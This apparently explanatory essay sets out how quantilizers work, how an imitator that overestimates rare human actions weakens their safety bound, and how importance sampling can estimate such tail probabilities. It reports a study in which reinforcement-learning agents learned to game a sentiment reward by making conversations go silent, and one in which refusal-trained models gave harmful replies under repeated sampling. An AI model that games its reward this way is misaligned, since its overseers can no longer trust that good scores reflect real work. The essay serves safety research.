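# Importance sampling and rare-event simulation for checking an imitator's tail probabilities

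## Why a quantilizer needs to know how often people do rare things

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that pursues a goal without pushing it to the extreme. A conventional optimiser scores every available action with a utility function, a numerical measure of how well the action serves the goal, and takes the highest-scoring one. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action. It ranks the actions by utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q, measured by base probability. With q = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth. With q = 1, it copies the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero, it behaves more like an optimiser.

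Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed quantilizers to address utility functions that leave things out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that trades shares for profit and would accept causing a market crash to get it. The highest-scoring action is often one that exploits such an omission. If the base distribution describes what people ordinarily do, a random draw from its best tenth will usually be a competent action that a person might have taken anyway.

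Nobody can write that distribution down, so *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on how to build a quantilizer, proposes training a generative model on human actions and sampling from it. This model is the imitator, and m(y|x) is the probability it gives to action y in situation x. The human distribution h(y|x) is the probability that a person from the imitated group takes the same action in the same situation. Anyone with access to the model can compute m, but learning about h requires watching people or asking them.

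The safety argument for quantilizers is about the base distribution, which here is an imitator of people. The argument carries over to people themselves only if the imitator does not give rare, high-utility actions much more probability than people do, and both training data and test data contain few or no examples of rare actions. Checking these probabilities calls for rare-event simulation, the branch of statistics that estimates the probabilities of events too rare to count, and especially for importance sampling, which draws samples from a convenient distribution and corrects the result with weights.

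### The guarantee, and what it is relative to

Write Q(y|x) for the probability with which the quantilizer takes action y. Every action inside the top fraction keeps its base probability multiplied by 1/q, every action outside it gets zero, and an action on the boundary gets something in between. So Q(y|x) ≤ m(y|x)/q for every action. Now let c(y) ≥ 0 be any cost that the utility function leaves out. Nobody needs to know what c is. Multiply both sides by c(y), add up over all actions, and write C(Q) and C(m) for the expected cost under the quantilizer and under the imitator:

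C(Q) = Σ Q(y|x) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ m(y|x) c(y) = C(m)/q

In MIRI's plain version, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times.

People do not appear anywhere in that inequality. To bring them in, let A be the target event, the set of rare high-utility actions whose probability is under check; here it is the top fraction from which the quantilizer draws. The overestimation factor of an action is m divided by h. Suppose it is at most r for every action in A, so that m(y|x) ≤ r·h(y|x). Then

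C(Q) ≤ (1/q) Σ m(y|x) c(y) ≤ (r/q) Σ h(y|x) c(y) ≤ (r/q) C(h)

where both sums run over A. A perfect imitator has r = 1 and the factor is 1/q as before. An imitator that is ten times too generous with some action in A turns a factor of 10 into a factor of 100. Underestimates do no harm to the bound. They make the quantilizer less useful, since it will seldom do some of the good things people do, but they do not make it more dangerous.

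The condition has to hold for each action separately. If A contains a harmless action that people take more often than the imitator does, and a ruinous one that the imitator takes more often than people do, m and h can agree on the total probability of A even though the expected harm under the quantilizer is many times the expected harm under the human distribution.

The bound also fails wherever h(y|x) = 0 and m(y|x) is positive, because no finite r works there. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, takes human demonstrations as the base distribution and proves a general form of this. If a strategy gives any probability to an action that the demonstrators never take, some hidden cost consistent with all the demonstrations makes the strategy do arbitrarily badly. Carey adds that the guarantee needs a ceiling on the hidden benefits of actions.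 If ordinary human actions carry large hidden harms and equally large hidden benefits, the average looks harmless, but the quantilizer may keep the harms and lose the benefits.

Since r is infinite as soon as the imitator does one thing people never do, a gentler measure is useful beside it. The excess mass is the total probability by which m exceeds h, counted over those actions in A where it does exceed it. Split m into the part that stays within h and the part that sticks out. If no single action can cost more than some c_max, the same steps as before give

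C(Q) ≤ (C(h) + c_max × excess mass) / q

An excess mass of 0.001 at q = 0.1 therefore adds at most 1% of the worst possible cost. But if the excess mass is close to q, nearly all of the quantilizer's draws may be things that people do not do.

The analysis so far covers a single decision. If a quantilizer makes two decisions independently, and only a particular pair of actions causes harm, the factors for the two decisions multiply, so r/q = 100 becomes 10,000. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

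Carey also tested quantilizers, using networks trained on recorded play in three video-game and simulated-robot tasks. He names two sources of error that the theory ignores: the agent has only samples from the base distribution, and the trained network only approximates a quantilizer. A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in Video Pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee.

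### Why an imitator should overestimate

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect an imitator to overestimate the probabilities of rare actions, rather than err equally in both directions. In a situation unlike any in its training data, an imitator cannot reliably predict what people would do. If its probabilities reflect that uncertainty, it must assign some probability to actions that people would in fact never take, because it has no evidence to rule them out. An agent that searches for high utility can then find those actions and make them more likely.

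Their setting closely resembles quantilization. The agent learns by reinforcement, and a limit on its KL divergence from the imitator keeps it close to the imitator. This divergence, measured in nats, is the average over the agent's actions of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability to the imitator's. Apart from ties on the boundary, a quantilizer multiplies the imitator's probability of every action it can take by 1/q, so its divergence is ln(1/q), which is 2.3 nats at q = 0.1.

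The imitator in the theory is an idealised Bayesian. It mixes the predictions of all computable models of the demonstrator, starts with more weight on shorter programs, and updates the weights on what it observes. Theorem 1 applies when something happens for the first time. For any utility function and any target below the best achievable value, there is then a policy that beats the target but has only a small KL divergence from the imitator. The divergence is at most a constant plus the lengths of the shortest programs that compute the utility function, the new event, and one number that fixes the target. This bound doesn't depend on the demonstrators, so it holds even if they would never behave as the policy does.

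The proof pairs each model in the mixture with a twin that predicts exactly the same actions until the new event and near-optimal pursuit of utility from then on. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits Δ, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. The two make identical predictions before the event, so data from that period cannot change the ratio of their weights. When the event comes, at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight therefore lies on models that predict near-optimal pursuit of utility.

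The proof shows that the imitator gives *every* course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the utility-seeking policy gives it. This is stronger than the theorem's bound on KL divergence, which is an average and may not constrain the probability of any single action much. A quantilizer whose q is smaller than 2^(−Δ) can fill its whole top fraction with actions the utility-seeking policy would take.

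How worrying that is depends on Δ. Cohen and colleagues call the constant small, about as much code as it takes to implement a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But a compact program can run to hundreds of bits, and 2^(−300) is far below any q anyone would use. Taken literally, the theorem is a much greater concern for a long-lived agent with a large divergence budget than for a clerical assistant at q = 0.1. More training data helps little, though. The share shrinks because the simplest event yet to occur becomes more complex as experience accumulates, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

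A smaller result in the same paper holds without an idealised imitator. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so the agent can be far from people even when both are close to the imitator. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the imitator and the agent both take it once in a thousand times. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero and people's divergence from the imitator is about 0.001 nats, but the agent's divergence from people is infinite. Standard training reduces people's divergence from the imitator, which penalises the imitator heavily for missing things people do and very lightly for occasionally doing things they never do.

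To test whether this happens in a real system, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model that they described in 2024 as nearly state of the art, though newer models have since far surpassed it. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments), and Mixtral itself wrote the student's. A separate sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward from 0 to 1 for how positive the student sounded. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the conversation was limited to either 10 or 20 nats. They did three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little.

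The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and once both sides are silent, Mixtral readily predicts that the silence will continue. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns to establish this pattern and needed little for the rest of the conversation. With 20 nats it could maintain the silence firmly, but with 10 it only partly succeeded. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained model's teacher to the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time.

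Ten nats correspond to a factor of e^10, about 22,000, so a quantilizer with q = 1/22,000 would have the same divergence. The paper considers it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a hesitant student with silence. If so, the overestimation factor for that behaviour is well above 1. This is a sensible guess about h, but the experiment contains no human teachers. The experiment also did not confirm the link between high reward and simplicity, as the paper acknowledges, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. It does add a sense of scale to the theorem. Ten nats are about 14 bits, so a behaviour that is itself simple can require far less divergence in a real language model than a count of program lengths would suggest.

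*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but no one has a practical version of it. For existing imitators, someone has to measure the tail probabilities.

### The purchasing clerks

Suppose a company trains an imitator on the correspondence of its purchasing clerks, who order goods and deal with suppliers. It then builds a quantilizer on the imitator, using the money saved in each exchange as the utility function. Let A be the set of aggressive replies, such as threats to withhold payment or to have the supplier struck off the approved list. These replies save money in the short run, but they also drive suppliers away, and the utility function doesn't include that loss.

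Disputes make up 1% of the situations a clerk meets. In a dispute, the imitator gives an aggressive reply 10% of the time, while people give one 1% of the time. In all other situations, the imitator practically never gives an aggressive reply, while people give one 0.2% of the time, on bad days. If q = 0.1 and aggressive replies score highest, the top tenth of the imitator's replies to a dispute are all aggressive.

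| Situations | Share of use | Imitator (m) | People (h) | Quantilizer (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 1% | 10% | 1% | 100% |
| All others | 99% | practically 0 | 0.2% | practically 0 |
| Together | 100% | 0.1% | 0.208% | 1% |

The guarantee holds in disputes, where the quantilizer replies aggressively ten times as often as its base distribution, the most that q = 0.1 allows. But the base distribution already replies aggressively ten times as often as people do (r = 10), so the quantilizer does so 100 times as often as people (r/q = 100).

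The totals in the bottom row hide the problem in disputes. Over all situations, m(A) = 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, and h(A) = 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.002 = 0.00208. Someone who compared only these two figures would conclude that the imitator is about half as aggressive as the staff. The quantilizer's total, 1% of situations, is also less than five times the human total, well within the factor of 10 that the company expected. The excess mass is a better guide because it compares the imitator with people in each kind of situation. It is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 in disputes and zero elsewhere, which averages 0.0009 over all situations. Nine tenths of the probability the imitator gives to aggressive replies is therefore in excess of what people give them in the same situations.

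The error would hardly raise the imitator's training loss either. If we count only whether a reply is aggressive, the divergence of people from the imitator is about 0.07 nats in a dispute. Because disputes are rare, this averages to 0.0007 nats per situation.

### What it costs to count

The direct way to estimate h(A) is to record what clerks do and count how often A occurs. With n independent records and a true rate p, the estimate's relative error (its standard error divided by p) is √((1−p)/(np)). For small p this is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of occurrences. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 occurrences, which at a rate of 0.001 means recording about 100,000 human actions.

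Bounding a rate takes fewer samples than estimating it. If the true rate of aggressive replies were 0.001, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 actions would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So 3,000 actions with no aggressive replies bound the rate by 0.001 with 95% confidence. In the silent teacher example, bounding the rate by one in 22,000 would take about 66,000 human conversations with no occurrence.

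Such a bound can never show that the overestimation factor m/h is small, because an upper limit on h gives only a *lower* limit on m/h. A run of 3,000 observations without the action can show that an imitator giving it a probability of 0.01 overestimates it by a factor of at least 10. To establish that m ≤ r·h, someone has to observe people taking the action often enough to give a lower limit on h.

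The clerks' case is harder than estimating a rate of 0.001, because the relevant event is an aggressive reply in a dispute, which occurs in only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of all situations. Plain sampling from everyday work would need about a million situations to estimate that rate to within 10%.

### Sampling from one distribution to learn about another

Most of those million situations would be routine orders that have no bearing on the matter. It is tempting to show clerks a great many disputes instead, but then the results no longer describe ordinary work. Importance sampling corrects for the distortion. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real use, let f(x) be the quantity whose average is wanted, and let s(x) be the proposal distribution, the one from which situations are actually drawn. Multiplying and dividing by s(x) changes nothing:

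Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ s(x) × (p(x)/s(x)) × f(x)

The left side is the average of f in real use, and the right side is the average of f times the importance weight p(x)/s(x) over draws from the proposal. If the proposal produces a situation fifty times as often as real use does, each draw of that situation gets a weight of 1/50. The only requirement is that s(x) be positive wherever p(x) f(x) is not zero, because weighting can't correct for situations the proposal never produces.

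Suppose the company has a context pool, a collection of recorded situations representative of use, and draws 1,000 test situations from it so that half are disputes. Each dispute then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each other situation has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The clerks would be expected to reply aggressively in 5 of the 500 disputes. The weights of those 5 replies add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the correct share of all situations that are disputes with an aggressive reply. A plain sample of 1,000 would contain about 10 disputes and most likely no aggressive replies to them. Estimating this share with the new proposal takes a fiftieth as many responses as plain sampling.

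However, the same data do not give this gain for every question. For estimating the overall rate, h(A), this proposal does worse than plain sampling. Among the 500 ordinary situations, we expect one aggressive reply, with weight 1.98. Including it gives 2.08/1,000 = 0.00208, the correct value of h(A), but 95% of that estimate comes from a single reply. With two such replies, the estimate would have been 0.00406, and with none, 0.0001.

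Importance sampling requires knowing both probabilities in the weight, at least up to a constant, which limits its use with people. The pool provides p(x) for situations, and the imitator provides m(y|x) for its own actions, so one can make the imitator produce unusual replies more often than usual and correct for this with weights. For human actions, the weight would be h(y|x) divided by the proposal probability, but nobody knows h(y|x). Nor can anyone make a clerk act aggressively fifty times as often as usual and still call the result a clerk's behaviour. A better proposal can put people in the relevant situations more often, but it cannot increase how often they do rare things there.

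### Two ways to define the target event

Whether that limitation matters depends on how we define A. One definition uses a fixed utility threshold, so that an action belongs to A if it saves more than a certain sum, whatever the situation. Then m(A|x), the imitator's probability of A in situation x, varies between situations. In the clerk example, it is 10% in disputes and practically zero elsewhere, so the imitator's aggressive replies are rare mostly because disputes are rare. Testing only disputes removes that part of the difficulty. In 100 disputes, the imitator gives about 10 aggressive replies and people give about one, a difference that a morning's work with a few clerks could reveal.

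The other way is to define A as the set the quantilizer draws from, which is the top fraction q of actions in each situation, with no fixed threshold. For a dispute at q = 0.1, the two definitions give the same set of aggressive replies. For a routine order they differ, because hardly any actions reach the fixed threshold, while the top tenth still contains actions, perhaps the imitator's firmer requests for a discount.

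When A is defined as the top fraction, m(A|x) = q in every situation, apart from ties, so ranking situations by m(A|x) is useless. The rarity now comes from the action rather than the situation. If q is 0.0001, even people whom the imitator matches perfectly will take an action in A once in 10,000 tries, whether they are handling a dispute or a routine order.

At q = 0.1, people should land in A a tenth of the time, and 900 responses measure that rate to within 10%, but a pooled count is no safer than it was before. Suppose disputes are 1% of situations, and clerks land in the top tenth 10% of the time in ordinary situations but 1% of the time in disputes. Their overall rate is then 9.91%. A sample of 900 is too small to distinguish that from 10%, and the quantilizer would still send threats in every dispute.

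## Finding the imitator's rare high-utility actions by simulation

The company can learn half of what it needs from the imitator alone, using only computer time, before it asks clerks anything. This half consists of m(A|x), the imitator's probability of the target event in situation x, and a list of the kinds of action that make up this probability. The company needs the list because it can't ask clerks about an action that no one has found.

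Every technique of rare-event simulation works on the imitator because the imitator is a program. The company can run it on the same dispute a million times, or stop it halfway through a reply and continue from that point as often as it likes. The company can also compute the probability of any finished reply. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the reply gives m(y|x). The company can't do any of this with a clerk, partly because a clerk would remember having already handled the dispute.

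The sum m(A|x) is harder to compute than any single m(y|x), because A contains so many replies. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, chooses each token from 50,257 options, so it can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*), which is more terms than any computer can add up.

There is a shortcut for very simple events, such as the set A of replies that contain one particular token. We generate ordinary replies and, at every step before the token has appeared, record the probability that the model gives it as the next token. Adding these probabilities along each reply and averaging the sums over replies gives an unbiased estimate of the probability of A, since the token can appear for the first time at only one step. Yang and colleagues used about a million GPT-2 texts in this way to estimate a probability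 of 4 × 10⁻⁹ with a relative error of 0.74%, although the token had almost no chance of appearing in any of them. Getting within 10% by counting appearances would take about 25 billion texts.

Aggressive replies have no such token because a threat can be worded in many ways, so the company has to sample. Plain sampling is enough if A is common, as it is in a dispute at q = 0.1. At q = 0.0001, measuring m(A|x) to within 10% takes a million replies for each situation, so a better proposal distribution starts to be worth designing.

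### The perfect proposal

Let s(y|x) be the proposal distribution for replies to situation x. Each reply in A then has the importance weight m(y|x)/s(y|x), and each reply outside A counts as zero. The estimate of m(A|x) would have no variance at all if every draw contributed the same number. For that, s must never produce a reply outside A, and inside A the ratio m(y|x)/s(y|x) must be a constant. Since the probabilities under s have to add up to 1, the constant can only be m(A|x). The zero-variance proposal is therefore

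s*(y|x) = m(y|x) / m(A|x) for y in A, and 0 otherwise

This is the imitator's own distribution restricted to A. Every draw has the weight m(A|x), so a single draw would give the exact answer.

Computing the weight requires m(A|x), the number we set out to find. Drawing from s* is no easier. Running the imitator until a reply lands in A takes 1/m(A|x) runs on average, so it is no faster than plain sampling. Writing such a reply token by token would require knowing, for every unfinished reply, the probability that it will end up in A, and before the first token that probability is m(A|x).

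The perfect proposal is still useful as a standard for judging real ones. Let a be the probability that a draw from the proposal lands in A, and let D be the variance of the weights inside A divided by the square of their mean. With n draws,

(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − a)/a + D/a]

Yang and colleagues give this formula in slightly different notation. The first term is the penalty for draws that miss A, and the second is the penalty for spreading the hits unevenly, which gives some replies in A too little proposal probability and very large weights. Both terms are zero for s*. A proposal that makes the event common is still bad if it does so by producing the same few replies over and over.

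### The cross-entropy method

Reuven Rubinstein developed the cross-entropy method to approach s* without sampling from it. The standard account is a 2005 tutorial by de Boer, Kroese, Mannor and Rubinstein. The user first picks a family of distributions that are easy to sample from, and the method looks for the member with the smallest KL divergence of s* from it. This amounts to finding the member that makes draws from s* most likely, which is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, except that no draws from s* are available at the start. The method gets round this by working up to the event in rounds:

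1. Take the original distribution as the first proposal and draw a sample from it.
2. Score the draws and find the score that the top tenth of them exceed. If this is beyond the threshold that defines A, use the threshold of A.
3. Keep the draws above that level, and weight each by its original probability divided by its probability under the current proposal.
4. Refit the proposal to the weighted draws and sample again.
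5. After a refit at the threshold of A itself, stop. Draw a fresh sample from the final proposal and compute the importance-sampling estimate.

Take an action whose score follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let A be a score above 4. The probability is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 31,600. As proposals, allow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and any mean. Refitting then just sets the mean to the weighted average of the kept draws. With very large samples in each round, the method goes through these values:

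| Round | Proposal mean | Level exceeded by the top tenth | Level used | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4 | 4.23 |

In each round, the new mean is the average of the part of the original normal distribution above that round's level. This equals the original density at the level divided by the original probability of exceeding it, which in the first round is 0.1755/0.1 = 1.755. The intermediate levels are necessary because 1,000 draws from the original distribution have only a 3% chance of including a score above 4, so there would usually be no such scores to fit the new mean to.

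Under the final proposal, 59% of draws exceed 4. The two terms in the bracket of the error formula are 0.70 for the misses and 3.80 for the uneven weights. They sum to 4.50, so a relative error of 10% takes 4.50/0.01 = 450 draws. Plain sampling needs about 3.2 million. Even with 1,000 draws for each of the three rounds, the whole procedure uses about a thousandth as many draws as plain sampling. Minimising KL divergence isn't quite the same as minimising variance, but the mean with the lowest variance, about 4.12, would save only three of the 450 draws.

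This example makes the method look better than it is, because there is only one number to fit and the family contains a distribution that resembles s* fairly well. A proposal for text has to set a probability for every possible next token after every possible beginning. Yang and colleagues applied the classical method to GPT-2, with 300 rounds of 128 texts. It made a token with a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁴ only 1.6 times as common, and two rarer tokens turned up once each in 64,000 final draws. A simplified version that leaves out the weights did better on texts of ten tokens, but it had no measurable advantage over plain sampling on texts of 50 tokens.

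### When the rarity lies in the situation

The two definitions of A match a division in research on language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a case where the rarity comes entirely from the situation. Its models always output the most probable next token, so the input determines the output, and the paper estimates how often a random input makes the model output a given token.

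They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of English words, with every input token drawn independently. For each combination of model and distribution, they ran the model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) to establish the true probabilities, and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then limited each estimation method to 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With so few calls, even the most common target tokens would usually not appear in plain sampling.

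Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling. The simpler one uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the target's score, and makes the tokens that raise it more likely at each position independently. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs and favours those with a high target score, so it can also exploit combinations of tokens. A third approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the target would have the highest score, without searching for inputs that produce the target. One version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

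Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates using a three-parameter curve fitted to minimise the error. Fitting that curve requires known probabilities, which a company with a new imitator would not have. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling is likely to fail when it is hard to find even one input that triggers the behaviour. For the present purpose, though, extrapolation has a serious drawback because it estimates a probability without producing any examples to show the clerks.

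### When the rarity lies in the reply

If A is the top fraction q in each situation, we hold the situation fixed and search for unusual replies to it. Three papers from 2026 estimate the probabilities of rare outputs in this setting.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used a technique from statistical physics. The method cuts a finished text at a random point, uses the model to generate a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours high scores. Repeating this produces a Markov chain, a sequence in which each text depends only on the one before. In the long run, the chain visits each text in proportion to its probability under the model multiplied by an exponential bonus for its score. A series of chains with increasing bonuses produces samples ranging from ordinary texts to extreme ones, and combining all the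 samples recovers the model's probabilities without the bonus.

They tested this on TinyStories-8M, a model with a few million parameters trained on simple children's stories, by estimating how often it writes something very hard to read. For one opening line about a rhinoceros, they compared the chains with 4.2 million ordinary completions, using about 400 million tokens for each method. The ordinary sample had many empty bins in the tails, while the chains reached densities orders of magnitude lower. But when they compared the full chains with the first half of each, some of the tail estimates changed by nearly their own size. They conclude that those estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

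Some of the hardest texts to read were long repetitions of the syllable "ru". The model gave these texts high probability even though, as Dorman and colleagues remark, no human would write them. The check has to find actions like these, which score highly and are probable under the imitator but which people never take.

Their method needs only the model's completions and a score that changes smoothly. A quantilizer always supplies a score, because utility defines A, but that score may not be smooth enough. If a reply saves a great deal when it contains a threat and nothing otherwise, the score can't guide a chain of polite replies toward a threat.

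Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling with copies of the model that are more prone to the event. They choose one from a family of such copies by a cross-entropy criterion like the one above, computed on a tenth of their test queries. They applied the method to 313 harmful requests and five openly available models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

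The method used 10 to 20 times fewer draws than plain sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 draws were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. But the reference values came from 10,000 plain draws, in which an event with a probability of 10⁻⁴ occurs about once. Angell and colleagues also report much smaller estimates, one of them 5 × 10⁻¹², which the experiment cannot confirm. The method needs access to the model's weights, which a company that trained its own imitator would have.

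Rewording a request without changing its meaning often shifted the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. In one case the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised it from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.28. An imitator of clerks may well be just as sensitive. If so, the value of m(A|x) measured on one dispute would be a poor guide to its value on another, even when a clerk would treat both disputes the same way. The company would have to run the simulation on many recorded disputes from its context pool.

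### How rare the event can be

Yang and colleagues estimated much smaller probabilities, down to 10⁻⁹. Their 319 events were mostly of the kind "this token appears somewhere in the text", and they could verify most of the estimates with the shortcut described earlier. Their proposal is also a copy of the model that produces the event more often. It requires a differentiable surrogate, which is a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, is informative even on texts where the event doesn't happen, and has gradients a computer can calculate. The copies that Angell and colleagues use require examples of the event instead, which are hard to find when the event is rare. For token events, Yang and colleagues used the token's log probability, averaged over the steps, as the surrogate.

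For 50-token GPT-2 texts and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, importance sampling needed about 1,100 draws to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. With the training of the proposal included, the gain was still about 950-fold.

They also tested the Markov chain method of Dorman and colleagues on five of these events, using the surrogate as its score. They allowed it 128,000 texts per event, which they counted as 1.38 times the computation their own method used, including training.

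| True probability | Markov chain: share of hits | Markov chain: estimate | Trained proposal: share of hits | Trained proposal: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.10% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 62% | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007% | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 17% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 | 31% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 | 35% | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 | 26% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The chains got no hits on the three events rarer than about one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the chain's small steps, which can easily fail to reach an isolated group of texts. The first two rows suggest a simpler contributing cause, a weak bonus for high scores. The chains made the most common event less than twice as frequent as it is in ordinary text, and the next one about six times as frequent. A stronger bonus might have produced hits on the rarer events. The test doesn't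 settle how well Markov chains can do, because it covered only five events, the chains weren't tuned for each one, and Yang and colleagues invented a competing method. But it does show that a chain can give an estimate of zero for an event that happens, and Yang and colleagues warn that it may do so while passing the usual convergence tests.

The trained proposal did less well when the event could happen in many ways. For texts that contain three given words in any order, the best gain was 196-fold in draws and 11-fold once training was counted. Training is also not worthwhile for common events. When the three words had to appear in a fixed order, plain sampling was more efficient at a probability of 10⁻⁴, and the trained proposal overtook it only at about 3 × 10⁻⁵. By that measure, the company has a strong case for training a proposal at q = 10⁻⁶ but none at q = 0.1.

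Most of these results are for estimates within a factor of ten, and the strictest standard in the averaged comparisons is a factor of about three. In the clerks' disputes, the imitator overestimates aggressive replies by a factor of ten, so an estimate of m(A|x) that is ten times too low could hide the problem entirely, and one that is ten times too high could make it look like a factor of a hundred. A company that needs m to within 10% should expect to need far more samples than the headline figures.

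In a forum post, Pernice and Aranguri measure how often the event occurs in blends of the model with a variant more prone to it, then extrapolate to the model itself. On one small model, this took up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling, but they tested how well it separated requests that ever succeed from those that don't, not how accurate its probabilities were. If the company rents its imitator and sees only the replies, it can use a method related to splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, but its probabilities are for an artificial distribution of prompts, not the situations that come up in real use.

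### Dividing A into cells

The simulation leaves the company with a large pile of aggressive replies, each with a weight. It now sorts them into cells, groups of replies similar enough that people would probably treat them alike. Adding up the weights in a cell and dividing by the total number of draws gives the imitator's probability for that cell. For disputes, the result might look like this:

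| Cell | Imitator's probability in a dispute |
|---|---|
| Threats to withhold payment | 6% |
| Threats to strike the supplier off the approved list | 3% |
| Threats of legal action | 0.9% |
| Threats to warn other buyers about the supplier | 0.1% |
| All of A | 10% |

Choosing how finely to divide involves a tradeoff. A cell that mixes replies clerks often send with replies they would never send has the same problem as pooled counts, on a smaller scale. But each additional cell is one more thing to ask people about, and dividing an event that is already rare among people makes each part rarer still.

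The proposal s* is best for estimating the total, but a different one is better for the list. Under s*, only 1% of the draws would be threats to warn other buyers, so measuring that cell to within 10% would take 9,900 draws. A proposal that divides its draws equally among the four cells, and keeps the weights even within each, needs only 300 draws to measure all four to within 10%.

A proposal that nearly leaves a cell out is far worse. Suppose it makes three of the four kinds of threat 13 times as common as the imitator does, but produces threats to strike the supplier off only once in 10,000 replies, where the imitator produces them three times in 100. In 500 draws there is a 95% chance of seeing none. In that case, more than nine in ten draws land in A, all with the same weight, and the estimate is 7%, with an apparent relative error of about 1%. The true figure is 10%, and the list lacks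 its second-largest entry. Effective sample size, a common measure of how even the weights are, would not reveal the problem. In most of the remaining runs, a single threat of the missing kind turns up with a weight of 300 and raises the estimate to about 67%. The average over many runs is correct, as the theory predicts, but hardly any single run gives an estimate close to 10%.

Training can create such gaps by itself. Each round learns from the current proposal's draws, so a cell that is rarely sampled early on becomes harder to find later. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights of the sampled replies cannot certify that the proposal covers the rest. A narrow surrogate has the same effect. When Yang and colleagues used a proposal built for one word on events that other words could also satisfy, the error grew. A surrogate for aggression that responds only to talk of payment will tend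 to find only the first cell. A surrogate that is too broad does less harm, since it only wastes draws on harmless replies.

Plain draws from the imitator are a partial safeguard because they don't depend on anyone's idea of where to look. Suppose the company fixes its list of cells, then generates 3,000 ordinary replies to disputes, and every reply that falls in A fits a listed cell. The unlisted part of A then has a probability below 0.001, with 95% confidence. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer would take an action from that part in fewer than 1% of disputes. At q = 0.0001, the same 1% bound requires three million replies. With only 3,000, every action the quantilizer takes could still come from an unlisted cell.

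## Choosing which situations to put to people

Simulation provides only the imitator's data for the comparison. The human data has to come from clerks, and the company can choose which situations to put to them but not how they reply.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, work under the same constraint. They want to test classifiers on events so rare that a person may have to label a million examples to find one. Ordinary importance sampling would allow any proposal for situations and responses together. Since nobody can bias the person who answers, they allow only proposals of the form q(x)p(y|x), in which the tester picks the distribution of situations and the response comes from the person's own distribution. In the notation used here, where q is already the quantilizer's fraction and s is the proposal, this is s(x)h(y|x). The target is p(x)h(y|x), so the importance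 weight is

p(x)h(y|x) / (s(x)h(y|x)) = p(x)/s(x)

The unknown h cancels, so the company knows every weight exactly, even before the clerk has read the situation.

### The best mix of situations

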